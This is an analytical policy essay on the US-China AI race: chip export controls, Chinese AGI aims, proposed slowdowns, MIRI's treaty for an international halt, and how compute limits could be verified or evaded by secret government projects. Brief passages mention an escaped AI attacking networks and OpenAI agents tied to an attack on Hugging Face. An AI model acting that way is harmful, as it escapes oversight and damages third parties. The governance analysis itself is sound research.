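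Other specialists think China is already racing. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* treats AGI as a shared goal of the national government, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing can pursue both AGI and applications, because the state builds compute centers and funds research while companies put the results to use. It cites Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But an executive's speech is weak evidence of government policy, and a country that wanted only applications would also build compute centers. The position of CNAS and Qian fits the evidence better.

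The controls may have affected what kind of AGI Chinese researchers pursue more than how fast they pursue it. Many prominent Chinese researchers believe that general intelligence requires a body, and that AI will have to learn by acting in the physical world. Qian suggests that a shortage of compute encourages this view, because China has plenty of robots and factories. But the belief is also sincere and has a long history. Zhang Bo, a scientist at Tsinghua University, pioneered Chinese research on the subject in the 1980s.

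Official statements also don't always reveal what laboratories are doing. In February 2026, MiniMax said that AI was generating 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai had reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. American companies would see both as steps toward AI that improves itself, but neither Chinese organization described its work that way, so a search limited to statements about AGI would miss them. Neither example shows a reaction to the controls, since automating programming is worth doing for ordinary commercial reasons.

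### Spending, secrecy and safety work

China's spending on AI has risen, but it isn't clear that chip controls caused the increase. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI. The bank announced this in January 2025, the same month that OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate data center project. The bank could have been responding to American spending, which would be a kind of race, but not one that chip controls had caused.

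Later that year, the Chinese government tried to restrain some AI investment. Fortune (2025) reported in August that an official had promised to avoid "disorderly competition" in AI, a month after President Xi Jinping warned about excessive investment by local governments. The government wanted to avoid a repeat of the overcapacity that had hurt the electric car industry. A government in an all-out race would probably worry less about waste.

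Transformer also notes that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's compute, which a serious state program to build AGI would need. Chinese private investment is small by American standards. Z.ai raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This gap is better evidence of Chinese companies' limited funding than of their goals.

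The clearest change in behavior is in chipmaking, where large Chinese buyers have responded to tighter controls by shifting spending to domestic suppliers. But a country can want to make its own chips to protect its economy without wanting to reach AGI first.

There has been some movement toward secrecy. Chinese authorities told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. This looks like a security dilemma, with a government guarding its experts because it distrusts a rival. Yet Chinese companies still publish the weights of many of their best models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI.

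China's official work on AI safety has grown since the controls. In February 2025, Chinese AI experts and policy specialists launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, with government support. That July, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance. These steps suggest that the government had not decided to sacrifice safety for speed, though they do not prove that laboratories became more careful.

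American restrictions may do more harm by making cooperation on safety difficult. The US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, and the international network of safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report in The Wire China that some American experts blame the export controls for making it harder to work with China on AI governance. A Chinese laboratory could then be less safe because it learned less from others, even if nobody there chose to take more risk.

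### Beijing's reaction to the September 2026 proposal

In his September 12 essay, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down. He also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. The reaction in China was hostile.

Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Cold War phrase comes from the headline, not the ministry's quoted remarks. The ministry may not have been talking about Amodei. On September 9, three days before the essay, it had said almost the same thing about American accusations of distillation (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

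China's foreign ministry responded to the calls for a slowdown on September 14. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In the quoted remarks, Guo criticized the tone of the American debate but did not say whether China would ever agree to slow down.

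The Chinese telecoms expert Ma Jihua told Qi that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no American company would slow down itself. According to Stan, the Chinese technology analyst Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

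*美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), an essay republished by the Chinese business site Huxiu, called the proposal for a joint slowdown a "Hongmen banquet", a Chinese expression for an invitation that is really a trap. It argued that a joint slowdown would need model tests, monitoring of compute and outside verification, and that American companies' existing standards for these could become international rules that limit how far China can catch up. If China refused to join, others could accuse it of neglecting safety.

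State media chose some of these commentators, and none of them speaks for a Chinese laboratory. Their remarks are good evidence of how Chinese critics saw the proposal, but they don't show that anyone in China developed AI faster because of it.

### Slowing down while holding a rival back

A slowdown could plausibly preserve the American lead. In Parrack's analysis, a leading American laboratory under a 15% cap on capability research would advance at about 0.92 times the speed of its Chinese counterpart, which would therefore catch up only slowly.

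If stricter chip controls also halved the Chinese laboratory's compute, it would slow to 0.71 of its former pace under the square-root rule for research speed. The American laboratory would then advance 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese one, and its lead would grow throughout the slowdown. Beijing would see its rival moving further ahead while claiming to hold back for everyone's safety.

In a slowdown without new controls, the American companies would visibly give up some of their lead, which would show that they mean what they say about the danger. With tighter controls they give up much less, so China has much less reason to believe them.

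Amodei can reply that Washington would never allow a slowdown that handed the lead to China. President Trump rejected even the version with chip controls, for fear that China would catch up. The controls therefore make a slowdown easier to defend in Washington but harder to defend in Beijing. How much the difficulty in Beijing matters depends on whether the slowdown needs China's help. A short American slowdown might not need it as long as the lead holds, but a long one probably would, and then the harm from China's distrust could outweigh the benefit of the extra months of lead.

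### Why controls might calm the race

China may want to race harder but be unable to. A laboratory that loses half its compute has to double the share it uses for frontier research to do as much research as before. If that share was already above 50%, the laboratory cannot fully make up the loss without finding more chips or using them more efficiently. So a rival can become much more determined and still move more slowly. The danger is that it frees compute for research by cutting safety testing.

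There is some evidence that scarcity has led Chinese companies away from the American style of racing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less money, it would not make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on ever larger models. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks industry constraints and government policy have led them to compete instead on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. If this is right, the controls gave China a reason to do something other than race for AGI.

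Supporters of controls also argue that a wide lead lets the leader develop AI more safely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of it for alignment work at the most dangerous moment and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues reply that the lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would, since it has said it is pursuing global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. They add that China might attack before the United States could finish. They admit that this is hard to imagine between two nuclear powers, particularly while AI still looks harmless, but think it would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Their doubt about the leader's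 motives is the more immediate problem, because a lead that isn't used for safety doesn't bring the promised benefit.

A shortage of chips might also make China more willing to negotiate. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, after more than three years of controls. The controls had evidently not made talks impossible. But Washington was loosening its chip controls around the time of the meeting, according to an analysis from Fudan University. China may have agreed to the dialogue because it was short of chips, because the United States was offering some, or for reasons unrelated to chips.

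### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

If China understood that American superintelligence could neutralize its nuclear weapons, it would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it was finished. If the system were powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. And if the system obeyed its owners, those few people could gain enough power to end American democracy. A country would have to overcome all three dangers to win the race.

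Katzke and Futerman think this gives the two countries a trust dilemma over superintelligence rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's first choice is for both to hold back, and it races only if it expects the other to race. The payoffs below are made up to illustrate how trust affects that decision.

| A country's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
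| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so a country should hold back only if p is above two thirds. Suppose China puts p at 75%, and a new chip control makes it trust the United States less, so that p falls to 60%. China would then start to race. But if the control also lowers each of China's payoffs from racing by 1, the threshold drops to one third and China would keep holding back. A chip control can therefore start a race or prevent one, depending on how much it reduces China's trust and how much it reduces China's payoffs from racing.

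The argument's weakness is that it depends on governments believing in the danger. If a government thinks superintelligence will be easy to control and expects to win, it would rather race alone than have both sides hold back, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins", quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, suggests that at least one government may think this way. Katzke and Futerman's logic alone will not change its mind, but better evidence of the danger might.

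Their argument also applies less to chip controls than to a crash program to build superintelligence. They acknowledge that a country can seek a general lead in technology without joining such a race. But they also argue that a rival that thinks it can still win has less reason to attack than one that has fallen hopelessly behind. This should worry supporters of strict controls, because the wide lead that lets the leader take more care may also make its rival more desperate.

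### Does talk of a race create one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" and argues that the race between the United States and China began as a story. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and in his view the real race to AGI is among American companies. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that people and organizations associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story of a race with China. The danger is that the story could come true if American officials who believe it loosen safety rules and tighten chip controls, Chinese officials conclude that the United States is trying to dominate them, and China starts to race in response.

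There is good evidence that American companies have used the story of a race with China for their own ends. According to a Transformer article that draws on its author's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars of government money for OpenAI in 2017 by warning intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that California's SB 1047 would let China take the lead.

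Evidence that talk of a race has changed China's behavior is much thinner. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that America's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. This is the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, but it is one person's account. American politicians and executives have talked about a race since about 2017, and nine years later CNAS did not find that AGI had become China's guiding aim. If this talk is pushing China to race, it is doing so slowly.

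The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a rival can be dangerous without believing it is in a race. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier, whatever Beijing has written about AGI in its plans. Qian warns against judging China's determination by how often its leaders mention AGI, because Chinese laboratories automate AI research without using the word. If an American pause lasted long enough, Chinese companies could take the lead by continuing their ordinary work.

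Even so, it matters whether China is already racing. If it is, American restraint cannot start the race, but it could still cause the United States to lose. If it isn't, the United States has more time to slow down, but also more to lose from a policy that persuades Beijing to start racing.

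## Agreements that bind rivals and the risk of secret programs

If a restriction binds every capable developer, none can overtake the others by ignoring it. People who want a slowdown therefore often answer the argument that restrictions backfire by proposing to restrict everyone. Critics reply that a worldwide ban would push the work into secret programs, where nobody could check how careful the developers were.

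### Three ways to restrict everyone

A conditional commitment takes effect only when rivals join. Anthropic's support for a pause, for example, depends on several other leading developers stopping under the same conditions. A company or country that makes such a promise gives up nothing until the others act.

In the trust dilemma's made-up payoffs, a country gets 4 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. If it signs a conditional agreement, it risks the 0 only if the rival also signs and then cheats. Let q be the chance that the rival cheats after signing, and d the chance that the country finds out early enough to resume racing and get 2. Signing is then worth 4(1 − q) + 2dq, compared with 2 for not signing, so the country should sign if q is below 1/(2 − d). If it could never detect cheating, it should sign only if it thought the chance of cheating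 was below 50%. With a 90% chance of early detection, that threshold rises to about 91%, so it could sign even if it thought the rival would probably cheat.

Conditional commitments can stall because every party can wait for the others. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not, so it has never entered into force. Almost every country has stopped testing anyway, which suggests that an unfinished agreement can still influence behavior. But an AI training run is much harder to detect than a nuclear test, which seismologists can pick up from the shaking it causes.

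A treaty with compute limits would forbid training runs above a certain size. Governments could also control who gets new chips and on what terms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the nuclear treaty, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. A chip agreement could similarly offer a secure supply of chips to countries that accept monitoring.

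Limiting AI chip production requires the cooperation of only a few manufacturers, though this is less true each year. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chips already provide about a third of the compute Chinese companies use, so Beijing would have to limit Huawei's production as well.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They accept the premise of the backfire argument. They think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught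 up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. A developer would need approval and monitoring for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could do anything smaller freely. People could continue to use existing models, but nobody could train a new one at the frontier. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the agreement would allow. By comparison, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, and even then it permits the training. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it produces something dangerous.

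To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The American rule on rented compute, by comparison, starts at roughly 760 H100s. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to confirm that they were running existing models rather than training new ones.

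The size of the unmonitored clusters fits the training limits fairly well. An H100 working at half its top speed does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach the prohibited level. But they would take only about a week to reach the level that requires approval, so inspectors could easily miss smaller violations.

The agreement would also restrict research into better training algorithms, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, a sign that someone had continued the research.

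If a country stayed outside the agreement, the coalition would deny it chips and the equipment to make them. Anyone caught working toward superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and coalition members could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. These threats are more convincing against a small country than against the coalition's leaders, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and cannot safely use force against each other. If either one cheated, the other's most realistic response would be to leave the agreement and race, so the agreement would depend on detecting cheating early.

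The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up the American lead, could expose sensitive information to inspectors, and would create powers that governments might abuse. They also write that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to it, and they suggest building up to it in stages.

Another problem is that Scher and colleagues designed the plan for a world without AI that can do much of the work of AI research. They warn that once such models exist, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive monitoring. A year later, if Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up mainly by helping to build its successors, interviewing a few thousand researchers is no longer enough, because a monitored data center that only runs existing models could be doing the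 forbidden research.

### What outsiders could see

A frontier training run needs a great many chips, electricity, cooling equipment, and skilled people, any of which can attract attention.

Outsiders can look for chips in sales records and factory output, and for power in utility data. Infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat. Satellite photographs also show cooling equipment, which Cottier and Bye used to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. These methods work best on big sites. According to Ansari, the BLOOM language model, which an international group of researchers trained in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, as much as many ordinary office buildings use.

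Power use also does not show what a data center is doing. A climate simulation can look much like AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would confuse the two. Software that also measures network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors would get about 50 false alarms for each real violation if one data center in a thousand were breaking the rules.

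The researchers may be the hardest part of a secret AI program to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If dozens of well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and stopped changing jobs, foreign intelligence services would probably notice too. Some of them might also talk. But as AI does more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people.

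### How large a secret project would have to be

The size of a secret project depends on the model it is trying to train. The table assumes a 90-day run on H100s at half their top speed, with 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of power for the server and cooling.

| Operations in the run | H100s needed | Power | Compared with Horinger's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's limit) | 130 | 0.18 megawatts | 0.2% |
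| 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 1.8 megawatts | 2% |
| 10²⁶ | 13,000 | 18 megawatts | 16% |
| 10²⁷ | 130,000 | 180 megawatts | 159% |

A run of 10²⁷ operations would need a site larger than Horinger, and intelligence services would have a good chance of finding it. A run just above MIRI's limit would need 130 chips, which nobody could reliably find from space. A stricter limit therefore makes the agreement safer if countries comply, but harder to verify. A limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to check, but it would allow much more capable models.

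A project that slightly exceeds MIRI's limit is not necessarily dangerous, since it would produce a model weaker than many that already exist. The serious danger is that a government secretly improves its country's best existing model. A small project of this kind would hardly matter in an open race, because large companies would be far ahead, but under a ban it would only have to pass the point where everyone else had stopped to take the lead.

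A secret project with 5% of a leading laboratory's compute would do research at about 22% of the laboratory's speed, by the square-root rule that fits Parrack's estimate. In three years, it would make as much progress as the laboratory could make in eight months. That would leave it 28 months behind in an open race, but eight months ahead of everyone who obeyed a complete halt. The rule may not hold for such a small project, which might be unable to run some important experiments.

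By the same calculation, if dangerous AI were a year away at full speed, the secret project would need about four and a half years to build it, so the ban would delay the danger by three and a half years. If inspectors had a 30% chance of finding the project each year, the chance that it stayed hidden for the full four and a half years would be about 20%.

Whether a ban is safer than an open race depends on how dangerous the race would be. Suppose the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, while under a ban inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a secret project and can stop any they find. Even if a secret project were certain to start, and certain to cause a catastrophe if it finished, the ban would be no riskier than the race. The risk under the ban would be higher if inspectors were less likely to find the project or could not stop it.

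### What a ban would move into secret

A ban would move work into secret programs only if the people who stopped working openly carried on in secret, and most companies could not do that. They need money from customers and investors to pay for chips, and neither group is likely to support a laboratory that has to stay hidden. The leakage rate of a worldwide ban could therefore be low. Governments would do most of the work that continued, because they can pay for it without selling anything and can punish people who reveal it.

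Governments may run secret AI programs with or without a ban, but an agreement would give them another reason to do so, because a small lead becomes more valuable when everyone else has stopped. This is the strongest part of the objection.

The Soviet biological weapons program is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments did not learn how large the program was until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. The program was older than the treaty and had always been secret, so the treaty did not cause the secrecy. But the treaty did not stop the program, and it provided for no inspectors who could have found it.

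Inspections do not help much if they cover only the sites a government declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in secret while international inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. But intelligence services detected Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow, and Western leaders exposed it in 2009, about three years after construction began and before it had enriched any uranium.

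These cases range from about three years to seventeen, which is too wide to predict how soon anyone would find a secret AI project. They do suggest that an agreement needs ways to find undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the coalition cannot rely on countries to volunteer their chips, because a government that does not trust its rival will assume the rival has kept some back.

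### Verification in layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on AI development that uses thousands of advanced chips, so no single method has to catch every violation. One relies on security features built into the chips. Two use monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the chips. The other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower protection programs.

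If each of the six approaches had a 30% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, together they would have an 88% chance. If one weakness defeated the three that depend on hardware, the chance would drop to 66%. A mix of hardware and human sources is therefore more useful than several versions of the same device.

Baker and colleagues note that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Their approaches also suit higher compute limits better than lower ones. The team considered runs that need thousands of chips, such as one of 10²⁶ operations, but a run at MIRI's limit needs far fewer.

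In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country uses a share f of its chips for forbidden training and inspectors check n chips, the chance that they find at least one violation is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 1%, checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance. However, this works only for chips the inspectors know about.

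Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. One is a meter on the chip that counts operations and that the chip's owner cannot alter. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. If work began now, they would be ready between 2032 and 2034.

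Ansari argues that these devices need only reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than be impossible to break. This standard is sensible when inspectors can visit and ask questions, but it gives no protection if a government expels them.

### Why detection gets harder

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower every limit threefold each year to keep the same control over capabilities. The number of H100s that anyone could keep without monitoring would fall from 16 to one in two and a half years, or in five years if the research restrictions halved the pace of progress. Eventually the coalition would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

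Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A secret discovery of that size would give a hidden project almost two years of ordinary progress, and inspectors might have no warning.

Splitting a large training run across several sites could make it harder to detect, because each site uses less power and gives off less heat than a single large one would. Ansari also reports that software for recognizing training is less accurate when a run uses several cloud providers. Splitting a run slows it down because the sites have to exchange data, so large sites still have an advantage for large runs, but better methods could reduce it.

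Counting existing chips may be the most urgent problem because the stock grows every month. The Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies would have the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026. If an agreement's first count missed 1% of them, 46,000 would be unaccounted for, enough to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under a month. Estimates of smuggled chips vary so widely that an error of only 1% would be a very good result.

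Uncounted chips break down or become outdated, so a hidden stock loses value unless someone adds to it. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter agreement that would destroy existing chips and the factories that make them. They think a country that broke it might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they chose a less strict agreement so that people could keep using current AI. That choice means a much shorter warning if a country leaves the agreement.

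### The hotline and the White House accord

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI incidents but have not agreed to any limit on AI development. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, and that the talks left out chip export controls.

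Both governments announced the result at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington that week. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, and promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text is nearly identical but calls the technology AI. Neither passage mentions limits on training, inspections or penalties. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

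Much about the hotline was still unclear in mid-November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Its usefulness also depends on developers noticing their own accidents. In July, OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face had announced it. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the US government would have had nothing to report until OpenAI made that connection.

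The hotline could still keep a government from retaliating by mistake. If an escaped AI attacked its networks, the government might think a rival had ordered the attack, and a quick warning could correct that. A hotline requires no inspections, and neither country has to give up any of its lead. It also fits the early stage of MIRI's plan, which starts with confidence-building measures. But it would not reveal a secret program, since a government running one would not want to report its accidents.

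According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in November that the United States and China also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. If Chinese and American evaluators agreed on how to test a model, a later agreement could use those tests. For now the dialogue contains no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

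The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies to American companies. Six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed it on September 29. It asks for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

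Because competitors signed together, the accord partly addresses the worry that a more careful company will fall behind. A company that pays for audits is at less of a disadvantage if its main American rivals pay for them too. But the accord doesn't commit them to slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also places no duties on Chinese companies.

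Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's call is only weak evidence that China is more open to an agreement, because calling for coordination is easy when the other side is refusing it, and Xi did not offer to let inspectors into Chinese data centers.

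Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nobody has explained how either country would check that the other was complying. The American limits on rented compute took effect on the day the two presidents met, so tighter chip controls did not prevent this agreement. A limit on training would require much more from both governments, and China would have to accept it while the United States was still withholding chips.
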